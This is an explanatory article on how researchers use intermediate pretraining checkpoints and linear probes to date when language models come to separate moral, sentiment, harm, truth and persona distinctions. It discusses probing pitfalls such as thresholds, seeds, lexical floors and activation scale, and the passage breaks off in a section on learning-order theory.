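# Which semantic distinctions language models learn first in pretraining: moral, sentiment, harm, truth and persona features

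## What it means for a model to learn a distinction first

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers build one mainly through pretraining, in which they run a very large text collection through the network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Nobody labels this text as kind or cruel, true or false, praise or complaint, but models still come to separate these things internally, some earlier than others. Some developers publish copies of their models from many points in training, and researchers use these copies to work out which distinctions appear first.

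The answer depends heavily on what "learned" means, and on how one counts the time that has passed in training.

### Pretraining, checkpoints and activations

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training loss at that position is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "excellent" a probability of 0.05 after "The food was", and that word follows, the loss is 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over all the training text.

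In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the training program updates the weights once. Early in a run, the model's predictions are still poor. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, had a loss of about 2.84 after 20,000 steps, which means it gave the correct token a probability of roughly 6% (as a geometric mean), from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Some of the distinctions that researchers have dated appear well before step 20,000.

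A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. Researchers can run it like a finished model and examine its activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer of the network produces for each token. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B*, that model has 16 layers, each with 2,048 numbers per token. If sentences of praise and sentences of complaint produce activations in different regions of this 2,048-dimensional space, the model separates the two, whether or not its output shows this.

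A model fresh from pretraining is a base model. It continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which in Ai2's models has three stages:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example instructions and responses;
- direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of a better and a worse response;
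- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which it earns a reward when a response passes an automatic check.

Ai2 releases a separate model after each stage, so researchers can run the same test on all of them.

The distinction between a base model and an assistant is not sharp, because base training can include assistant-style text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training: pretraining, midtraining on a smaller set of selected data, and a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions, to prepare the model for later training. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* gives the share as 6% instructions and 8% written-out reasoning. Checkpoints from early pretraining come before midtraining, so they are better evidence than the final base model of what ordinary text teaches.

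### The distinctions

Seven kinds of distinction recur in this research. The grammatical, sentiment and moral examples follow the test sentences in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026).

- Grammatical: "She handed the finished report" against "She handed finished the report".
- Topical: "The goalkeeper saved the penalty" against "The court rejected the appeal".
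- Sentiment: "They served excellent food" against "They served terrible food".
- Moral: "She betrayed the woman" against "She greeted the woman".
- Harm: "How do I get into a stranger's email account?" against "How do I get into my own email account?"
- Truth: "Canberra is the capital of Australia" against "Sydney is the capital of Australia".
- Persona: "Alex kept the cash and returned the empty wallet" against "Alex returned the wallet with the cash inside".

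These kinds of distinction overlap. "Betrayed" is a moral word but also an unpleasant one, so a test built on that verb may partly measure sentiment. A request for help breaking into an account is harmful, and most people would also call it wrong. Researchers can reduce the overlap by choosing test sentences carefully, but they can't remove it.

### Four meanings of "learned"

A researcher who asks when a model learned the difference between "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" could mean any of four points in training.

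In the weakest sense, a model has learned a distinction once a linear probe, a simple classifier, can read it from the model's activations. Reblitz-Richardson trained such probes on 240 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, using early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. At step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the probes were right 76% of the time on average across the layers, up from about 59% on the untrained network. That is very early in training, but it establishes little, because a classifier that sees only which words occur, without using a language model, reaches 86% on the same material. By step 1,000, the model's activations for morally loaded words have moved apart from those for neutral ones.

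In a stricter sense, a model has learned a distinction when a probe can read it from the activations in sentence patterns the probe wasn't trained on. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with a different set of sentences, which keep the main verb fixed and change a milder word. For example, someone lies to her parents to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him. The probe was trained on three of the dataset's four sentence patterns and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words. Accuracy started near chance at 55%, reached 67% at step 2,000 and 78% at step 5,000, and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. The rise runs from about 4 billion to about 19 billion tokens. A word-counting classifier reaches only about 60% on this test, so the activations carry information beyond vocabulary. The distinction being tested is also slightly different, because "betrayed"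 and "greeted" differ in whether the act is morally charged at all, while "protect" and "humiliate" differ in whether the charge is positive or negative.

A third meaning is that the difference can be used to steer the model. A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, a researcher subtracts the average activation for one kind of text from the average for the other, then adds the resulting direction to the activations as the model writes. If adding a "betrayal" direction turns a bland story into one about treachery, the direction influences what the model writes. Reblitz-Richardson did not steer with the verb pair. The closest evidence comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), in which Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues extracted directions for character traits, including a malicious persona they call Evil.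 In OLMo-3 7B, they obtained directions that steered the model at about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens.

In the last sense, a model has learned a distinction when it shows in the model's output without intervention. For example, one might give the model "She betrayed the woman, and her friends thought she was" and see whether it continues with blame. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a measure of this type, the pass rate. They describe a character with a given trait, let the model continue, and calculate the share of continuations that a second model scores at 50 or more out of 100 for that trait. The pass rate generally rose over pretraining, but it did not track how strongly the directions steered the model. Directions taken from checkpoints with a low pass rate could steer as strongly as directions taken much later.

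The moral contrast becomes readable at 2 billion tokens and transfers to new sentences at 4 to 19 billion. A related trait can be steered at about 13 billion, and output keeps changing for the rest of the run. These figures don't form one timeline, because the steering and output results come from a model seven times the size, trained on different data. Those two measurements also depend on each other, because the method builds its direction from text the model wrote. The method can't extract a direction until a checkpoint can produce some coherent text with the trait, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that the direction may exist before their method can find it.

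Kinds of distinction can be compared fairly only if the same one of these meanings is used for each. The date for moral words, 2 billion tokens, comes from a probe, while the date for a malicious persona, 13 billion tokens, comes from a steering test. That difference in method could explain the whole gap, so the two dates don't show that models learn moral distinctions before persona distinctions.

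### The open models

Most developers publish only the final model's weights, or none. Research on the order of learning therefore depends on the few projects that also release intermediate checkpoints.

The research group EleutherAI designed the Pythia models for this purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order, then trained a second set on a copy of the data without near-duplicates. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step. No other model discussed here has such fine coverage of the very beginning of training.

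In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) then released two models, each trained on over four times as much text as Pythia. Amber, trained mostly on English text, has 360 checkpoints, and CrystalCoder (later called Crystal), trained on both language and code, has 143. *Crystal* (2024) justifies releasing so much on the grounds that otherwise only groups with the money to pretrain a model could study how training unfolds.

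Ai2 releases its OLMo models with their data, code and checkpoints. For OLMo-2 1B, it also released *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, a set of checkpoints from the start of training, saved every 1,000 steps from step 0. Ai2 produced this set in a second run after the original, and warns that the second run is not an exact copy. Both runs have the same architecture and starting weights, but they drift apart because large training runs are not fully deterministic. Reblitz-Richardson's early dates come from the second run, not the one that produced the finished OLMo-2 1B.

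Apertus is a multilingual model from a Swiss project led by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. About 40% of its pretraining data is in languages other than English, so it offers a check on findings from models trained mainly on English. Swiss AI's *Apertus 8B Instruct 2509* points users to the intermediate checkpoints, but these start late, with the earliest at 1.4% of pretraining (about 210 billion tokens), according to Moskvoretskii and colleagues.

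| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per step | Earliest public checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300B | 2.1M | Step 0, then step 1 |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26T | 4.6M | About 3.5B tokens |
| Crystal | 6.7B | 1.4T | – | 143 in all, about 10B tokens apart on average |
| OLMo-2 1B | 1B | 4.0T | 2.1M | Step 0, then step 1,000 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 7B | 5.93T | 4.2M | Step 0 |
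| Apertus-8B | 8B | 15T | 4.2M, later 8.4M | About 210B tokens |

(M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion. The figure for Amber assumes that its 360 checkpoints are evenly spaced, as its 360 portions of data are.)

The last column limits what we can learn from each model. The first Apertus checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, comes after every date given above for the moral contrast. Apertus can therefore show that a distinction is present by then, but not which distinction came first.

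### From steps to tokens

Papers often use training steps to say when a model learned a distinction, but the amount of text in a step varies between models. A step's size in tokens is the number of sequences in a batch multiplied by the length of each sequence. A Pythia step is 1,024 × 2,048, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run of 143,000 steps covers 300 billion tokens. An Amber step is 2,240 × 2,048, or about 4.6 million tokens.

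Each training step of OLMo-2 1B covers about 2.1 million tokens, based on Ai2's code repository, *OLMo*, which lists the last checkpoint of the main pretraining stage at step 1,907,359, after 4,001 billion tokens. So 1,000 steps are about 2.1 billion tokens, 10,000 steps are 21 billion (which matches the label on Ai2's checkpoint), and 36,000 steps are about 76 billion. A step in OLMo-3 7B is twice as large, at 4,194,304 tokens, so step 1,000 comes after 4.2 billion tokens.

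Dividing total tokens by total steps gives the number of tokens in each step only if the batch size never changes. Hernández-Cano and colleagues doubled the batch size for Apertus-8B after 8 trillion tokens. Dividing the run's 15 trillion tokens by its 2.6 million steps gives 5.8 million tokens per step, a batch size the run never used.

The developers' own training figures are the safest to use, because those in later papers differ from them and from one another. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) gives 5.9 trillion tokens for both OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, although Ai2 reports about 4 trillion for OLMo-2 7B. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists an Amber checkpoint numbered 410, but the developers describe 360 checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson gives about 2.2 trillion tokens for the finished OLMo-2 1B and about 10 trillion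 for OLMo-3 7B, while Ai2 reports 4 trillion and 5.93 trillion. The last OLMo-3 checkpoint in Reblitz-Richardson's study is step 1,413,814, which at 4,194,304 tokens per step comes to Ai2's figure of 5.93 trillion.

Such errors have little effect on a date given in steps, but they distort any date given as a percentage. Percentages are also ambiguous unless the total is specified. Reblitz-Richardson rejects the claim that moral encoding emerges in "the first 5% of pre-training" because it overstates what the simple probe can detect, but it is also unclear which period the 5% refers to. The study followed OLMo-2 1B for 36,000 steps, about 1.9% of the main pretraining stage. Five percent of the period studied is 1,800 steps, or 3.8 billion tokens. Five percent of the whole stage is about 95,000 steps, or 200 billion tokens, far beyond the last early checkpoint in the study.

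On the longer reading, the phrase gives no information about order. In the same study, sentiment passed the probe's threshold at step 2,000 and grammar at step 6,000. Both fall in the first 5% of the stage, as would anything else found in the first 36,000 steps. When Reblitz-Richardson writes of "the remaining 90% of training" after step 4,000, the phrase likewise refers to the period studied, and those steps are less than 2% of the full run. Percentages also depend on the length of the run. Step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens in both Pythia and OLMo-2 1B, but it is 0.7% of Pythia's training and 0.05% of OLMo-2 1B's, because Pythia's run is much shorter.

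Counting in tokens avoids most of this. The comparison is still inexact, because model families split text into tokens differently and train on different mixes of data, but 2 billion tokens is roughly the same amount of training text for any of them.

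## How probing a series of checkpoints dates a distinction

Researchers often date a distinction by training linear probes on the activations of each checkpoint, measuring how well the probes tell two kinds of sentence apart, and recording the first checkpoint where the score is high enough. Reblitz-Richardson's detailed study of OLMo-2 1B, for example, covers 37 checkpoints from step 0 to step 36,000.

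### From sentence pairs to an onset

The work starts with minimal pairs, sentences that differ in only one or two words, so that a classifier can't use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart. These pairs are hard to write. If the moral sentences are mostly about people and the neutral ones about machines, a classifier can score well by detecting people. Reblitz-Richardson selected the 240 moral pairs from a pool of 1,200 that a language model had written from hand-made examples. Automatic checks removed duplicates and pairs of very unequal length, and a language model then filtered out neutral sentences with moral content. An earlier version of the dataset still contained some of these sentences, and the results for one category, liberty and oppression, were unstable until Reblitz-Richardson removed them.

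The researcher then runs every sentence through a checkpoint and records the activations at each layer. A sentence of T tokens produces T vectors per layer, which the researcher averages into one:

x = (1/T) · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)

Here h₁ is the layer's activation at the first token, h₂ at the second, and so on. In OLMo-2 1B, x has 2,048 numbers, however long the sentence is. Averaging ignores the order of the activations, but x still contains some information about token order because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it.

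Next, the researcher trains a separate probe for each of the model's 16 layers. For the moral pairs, it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the sentence is the moral one, w is a list of 2,048 weights and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b to reduce −log p on moral sentences and −log(1 − p) on neutral ones. The language model itself doesn't change. Geometrically, the probe places a flat boundary in activation space, with the sentences it classifies as moral on one side and the rest on the other.

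The probe's accuracy is the share of new sentences it classifies correctly. Write A(ℓ, s) for the accuracy at layer ℓ of the checkpoint from step s. The researcher averages this over all L layers and applies a threshold θ:

Ā(s) = (1/L) · Σ A(ℓ, s)

onset = the smallest s for which Ā(s) ≥ θ

Reblitz-Richardson set θ at 0.70.

Averaging over layers can delay an onset or hide it. If probes on four of the 16 layers reach 95% while the other 12 stay at 50%, the average is 61% and the rule finds no onset, even though the distinction is easy to read in a quarter of the network. This matters for the sentences about lying to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother, because the layers where that contrast is most readable end up in the middle of the network. The average accuracy for these sentences levels off at about 77%, as it does for the grammatical pairs. Reblitz-Richardson can't tell whether the small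 model or averaging over tokens limits the score.

### How the threshold and the seed can reverse an order

An onset is a single number taken from a curve, and curves can cross. The following invented figures show the average accuracy of a probe for formal versus informal text, with two random seeds, and of a probe for past versus future tense.

| Step | Formality, seed 1 | Formality, seed 2 | Tense |
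|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 4,000 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 6,000 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The order in which two distinctions appear in the same language model can change with the threshold and the seed. With seed 1, formality reaches a threshold of 0.60 at step 2,000 and tense reaches it at step 4,000. If the threshold is 0.70, tense still reaches it at step 4,000, but formality doesn't until step 6,000, so the order reverses. With seed 2, formality reaches 0.70 at step 3,000 and comes first again.

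The seed is the number that determines an experiment's random choices, such as which pairs the researcher sets aside for testing and the probe's initial weights. It matters because the test sets are small. The "protect" and "humiliate" dataset has 40 test pairs, or 80 sentences. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on 80 sentences is about five percentage points. Averaging over 16 layers reduces this error less than averaging over 16 independent test sets would, because all 16 probes are tested on the same sentences.

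In Reblitz-Richardson's results, for example, that dataset had its onset at steps 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 with four different seeds. The grammatical pairs, run with one seed, had theirs at step 6,000, so this moral contrast came before grammar in only two of the four runs. The paper's ordering relies on the average of the four curves, which crosses the threshold at step 5,000. The moral verbs, sentiment and grammar were each run with one seed, so nobody knows how much their onsets would vary between seeds. For the moral verbs at step 1,000, the paper gives an accuracy of 76.0% in one analysis and 73.1% in another. Both pass a threshold of 70%, but only the first would pass 75%.

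The spacing of the checkpoints adds further uncertainty. With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, an onset at step 2,000 means the curve crossed the threshold between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Two onsets at neighbouring checkpoints could be almost simultaneous.

### Held-out pairs and untrained networks

A probe for OLMo-2 1B has 2,049 adjustable numbers, and the "protect" and "humiliate" dataset has 320 training sentences. With so few sentences in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore have to judge the probe by its accuracy on held-out sentences.

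Both halves of a pair must go on the same side of the split. If "She betrayed the woman" is in the training set and "She greeted the woman" is in the test set, a classifier based on words will have linked "the woman" with the moral label and will tend to get the neutral sentence wrong. Keeping pairs together prevents this and rules out memorised sentences, but the probe could still have memorised words, because "betrayed" can appear in several pairs. A stricter split would hold out every pair containing a given word. Reblitz-Richardson describes this check and two others, one with paraphrased sentences and one that breaks the link between the label and surface features such as length, but reports results for none of them. The author argues that the "protect" and "humiliate" sentences address the same concern more directly. They do for that contrast, but they can't show what the probe detected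 in the verb pairs.

A second problem is that a probe can score above chance on a network that hasn't learned anything. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, and the probe can use those differences. The moral probe scored 58.6% on the untrained model, so a threshold of 60% would have been only 1.4 points higher.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The researcher trains the same probe on B copies of the network with random weights, and calculates

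p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If seven of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, though the advantage grew in later layers. BERT may still represent sentiment. The random copies score similarly because much of a review's sentiment is in its individual words, and random layers preserve enough of that information.

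What the test rules out depends on what the researcher randomises. In an experiment with a small Pythia model, the paper keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them, then uses a probe to predict the locations of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. That figure fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The comparison isolates what the layers add to the word vectors. A series of checkpoints includes an untrained baseline at step 0, but that baseline is only one random network.

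### Control tasks and description length

A good score can also owe more to the probe than to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They took activations from ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. No fact about language explains these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

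selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was much better at memorising but hardly better at finding parts of speech, which is a good reason to use linear probes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer beat its second on accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.0.

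The same subtraction is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probes. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble language, because it gives a word such as "love" one fixed tag, when in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The ideal classifier for such a task would simply memorise the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the measure was misleading. Its method, which probes a model through prompts, scored 74.5% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper suggested otherwise.

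Control tasks also don't transfer directly to moral or sentiment probes, which label whole sentences. The nearest equivalent is to shuffle the labels among the training sentences. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) did this with a probe for ten emotions and got 10.6%, where guessing gives 10.0%. A result this close to chance suggests that no information leaked from the training set to the test set, but it is little help in judging whether a probe can succeed by memorising words. In Hewitt and Liang's task, a word keeps its tag in the test set, so memorising the tag improves the score. Shuffling sentence labels removes any link between words and labels, so there is nothing useful to memorise.

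Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a dataset, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the version they call online coding, she sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, and so on with more and more data. For n sentences, K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total length is

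L = t₁ · log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe after training on the first tᵢ sentences, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

For example, if each of 320 sentences has one of two labels, the labels take 320 bits to encode without compression. If the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after training on 20 sentences, each remaining label takes 0.15 bits and the total is about 66 bits. If the probe needs 160 sentences to reach that probability, the total is about 184 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the pattern is much clearer in the first case.

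Voita and Titov showed the advantage of description length over accuracy on ELMo's word vectors, the layer below those that take context into account. A probe was more accurate on random control tags than on real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%. Description length correctly ranked the real tags as better represented, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. It was also more stable. The random seed determined which of ELMo's first two contextual layers had slightly higher accuracy, but their description lengths stayed well apart. That stability would be useful for dating, where small differences in accuracy can move an onset by thousands of steps. Reblitz-Richardson cites the method but bases onsets on accuracy. But a short description length wouldn't rule out a vocabulary cue, because a list of telltale words is also easy to learn.

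### Word cues and the transfer test

The accuracy of a word-counting classifier is called the lexical floor. In the usual design, described in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), each text becomes a list of word counts, with rare words given more weight than common ones, and a linear classifier predicts the label from that list. On a set of prompts in that paper, short sequences of characters worked better than single words, word pairs or text length, so a floor based only on single words, like Reblitz-Richardson's, may be too low.

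In *From Encoding to Generation*, the emotion probe reached 63.6% at the best layer, 53.6 points above chance. But word counts alone reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's input word vectors reached 54.5%, so the layers add at most about nine points above this floor.

Lexical floors also make the order of onsets hard to interpret. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, the floor is 86% for the moral verbs, 80% for sentiment, 63% for the "protect" and "humiliate" sentences and 59% for grammar. The average onsets follow the same order, with the moral verbs first. Reblitz-Richardson notes this and concludes that onset timing can't separate a model's grasp of a distinction from how easily words reveal it. The order may show only that a model learns easy word cues before hard ones. A fair comparison of moral and sentiment onsets would need datasets with the same floor.

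The transfer test is a stronger check because it tests a probe on a sentence pattern it wasn't trained on. Reblitz-Richardson's dataset has four patterns, or constructions, each varying one thing: the motive for an act, its target, its consequence, or the role of someone involved. The words that differ all had to be mild, and the author excluded 47 strong ones, such as "murder" and "torture". In the finished OLMo-2 1B, a probe trained on three constructions classified the fourth correctly 84.8% of the time, almost as often as a probe tested on familiar constructions (85.8%). A word-counting classifier was correct 59.8% of the time.

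Word counts do worst on the construction that varies roles, separating its sentences only 57% of the time. In one of its pairs, a judge accepts a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner. The best probe reaches 85% on this construction, and a probe trained on the other three constructions reaches 81%.

This rules out a memorised list of words. Reblitz-Richardson draws the stronger conclusion that the model reads moral valence from context, but the evidence for that is less complete. A language model's vectors, unlike word counts, place words with similar meanings close together, so a probe that has picked up the unpleasantness of "humiliate" might apply it to "hurt" and "guilty" without using the rest of the sentence. The sentences that vary the target of an act count against this explanation, because in them the kinder act often goes with the sadder word. For example, giving bread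 to a "hungry" stranger is better than giving it to a "wealthy" one. This construction, like the other three, transferred at 80% or more. Running the same transfer test on the input word vectors alone would give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report that test.

### Whether the model uses the information

None of these controls can show that the model uses a distinction when it predicts text. A distinction may be readable from the activations only because it correlates with something else the model needs. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training models on tasks that did or did not require a particular property of a sentence, such as its tense or whether its subject was plural. Probes found the property about equally well in both cases.

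Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and measuring how much the word predictions changed. They found that a property's probe accuracy did not correlate with its importance for prediction. A probe's onset therefore dates when information becomes available, and the model may start to use it at a different time or never.

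Reblitz-Richardson made one exploratory attempt to compare the two for moral sentences, on three checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The author intervened on each of the model's 32 layers in turn and measured the effect on its output. The average effect rose from 0.01 at step 0 to 7.84 halfway through training, and was 7.95 at the end. In the last checkpoint, intervention had the most effect at layer 0, but the most accurate probe was at layer 10. The exact gap means little because probes on many layers scored close to 100%, which makes the choice of the best one unstable. Three checkpoints are also too few to date when the model began to use the information.

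### Saturation and fragility

Accuracy on easy probes quickly reaches a ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson's moral probe averaged 94.2% at step 4,000 and 95.3% at step 36,000, so its accuracy gave almost no information about whether the model's representation was changing between those steps.

Reblitz-Richardson proposed a second measure, called fragility, to fill this gap. After training a probe f on a layer's activations h, the researcher adds random noise ε to the activations of the test sentences and increases it until the probe fails. The critical noise of the layer is

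σ* = min { σ ∈ S : A(f, h + ε) < 0.6 }, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

A is the probe's accuracy, and S is a fixed series of noise levels, originally 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, with 30 and 100 added later. N(0, σ²I) means each of the 2,048 numbers receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. If no level in the series makes the probe fail, the layer's σ* is set to the highest level. A low σ* means the distinction is fragile.

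Critical noise depends on how far sentences lie from the probe's boundary. Suppose a sentence lies at distance m from the boundary, on the correct side. The noise moves it towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, so it ends up on the wrong side with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every sentence lies at the same distance, accuracy drops to 60% when σ is about four times m. Critical noise can therefore distinguish two checkpoints that both score 95% when sentences lie much further from the boundary in one than in the other.

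In the early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, critical noise continued to change long after accuracy had levelled off.

| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 73.1% | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Activation scale explains most of the apparent weakening of moral representations after step 10,000 in these figures, and most of their apparently much greater robustness in late layers than in early ones. The typical size of an activation in this model grows about eightfold with depth, from roughly 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones. If a layer's activations are eight times as large, the distances to the boundary are also eight times as large, and it takes eight times as much noise to make the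 probe fail, even though the sentences are no better separated relative to the size of the activations.

To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint, trained new probes and added noise on the new scale. Mean critical noise then stayed essentially flat, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000, whereas the raw figure had fallen from 18.3 to 4.7. The ratio between late and early layers at the later checkpoints also shrank, from between 7 and 15 to about 2. Even the remaining difference may not be real, because layers also differ in how their activations spread across dimensions, which rescaling doesn't change.

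Reblitz-Richardson had published the uncorrected results in June 2026, with the difference between layers as a main finding. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) explains that a fresh rereading caught the problem after publication, although earlier working sessions had gone over the same result many times. The corrected version of the June paper withdraws the claim that critical noise falls after accuracy levels off. For OLMo-3 7B, the raw figure rose from 2.9 at step 0 to 6.2 at the end of pretraining, the opposite of the late trend in the smaller model. There is no corrected figure for comparison.

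The same problem has affected other comparisons. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), also by Reblitz-Richardson, found that probes for moral dilemmas seemed more fragile than probes for simple moral statements, with critical noise of 3.6 to 3.8 against 5.0. After correction, the scores were between 9.3 and 10. The test used noise levels only up to 10, so it could not detect differences above that. In *Output Dilution* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, was 4.2 times as fragile as a standard one at equal accuracy. The relevant part of its layers produced output 74 times smaller in scale. A raw score is useful for measuring how much noise of a fixed size a model can tolerate, but it can't show that one model represents morality more clearly than another.

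Corrected fragility has so far added little to dating, because it doesn't reveal a later stage of moral learning while accuracy is flat. A harder test, such as transfer to new constructions, is more informative, because its scores kept rising for several thousand steps after the simple moral probe had levelled off.

### Three texts with the same accuracy

Reblitz-Richardson also used fragility to compare the effects of different training texts, by training three versions of OLMo-2 1B from its step 1,000 checkpoint. One version was trained on fables and fairy tales, one on short moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on non-moral text by Darwin. All three were trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

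| Training text | Size in tokens | Best layer's accuracy | Mean critical noise (raw) | Fragile layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative moral | 247,000 | 74.0% | 7.38 | 6 of 16 |
| Declarative moral | 500,000 | 75.0% | 5.63 | 10 of 16 |
| Non-moral | 420,000 | 75.0% | 6.94 | 7 of 16 |

The accuracies are practically equal, since one percentage point is about one of the 96 test sentences. The model trained on declarative statements nevertheless tolerated less noise. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the model memorising repeated templates, and its training loss did fall from 5.5 to 1.0, while the losses on the other two texts hardly moved.

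The scale problem affected this comparison, which the author had not expected because it compared the same layers in three versions of one model. Activations in the declarative version were about 10% smaller on average, and 15% to 20% smaller in the deep layers. The author therefore repeated the experiment and calculated critical noise directly from the sentences' distances to the boundary rather than from a coarse series of noise levels. Before correction for scale, critical noise was 2.90 for the declarative version, against 4.11 and 4.63 for the other two. After correction, the figures were 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87.

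The correction left the order unchanged but removed about two-thirds of the gap between the narrative and declarative versions. The remaining difference is 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero. The declarative text was also far more repetitive than the others. Without a fourth version trained on repetitive non-moral sentences, the experiment can't separate the effect of moral statements from the effect of repetition.

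## Why training picks up some distinctions before others

A probe can show when a distinction became readable, but not why it came before another. Researchers have proposed two explanations for the order in which neural networks learn. The first is that a network starts with the strongest statistical patterns in its data, whatever they are about. The second is that it learns simple statistics, such as which words are common, before patterns that depend on several words at once. An exact mathematical theory supports the first explanation, but it covers networks far simpler than a language model. The second has less theory behind it but more evidence from real language models.

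### Strong patterns first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives exactly how a small network learns facts about living things. The network takes an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It multiplies the input by a weight matrix, W₁, and the result by another, W₂. A network with a single matrix could make the same predictions, because W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, but it would learn them differently.

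In this theory, the training data matter only through a table of correlations, with a row for each property and a column for each item. Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks such a table into a sum of simple patterns, or components:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each component, v gives every item a position on some contrast, u gives every property a position on a matching contrast, and the singular value s measures how strong the pattern is. For example, suppose a canary and a salmon can both move, an oak and a rose both have roots, and each of the four also has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark and petals). Apart from a component that treats all four items alike, the strongest component contrasts animals with plants. It is √3 (about 1.7) times as strong as the component that contrasts the canary with the salmon, because it also covers the shared properties.

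If the network starts with small random weights and learns slowly, each component grows on its own:

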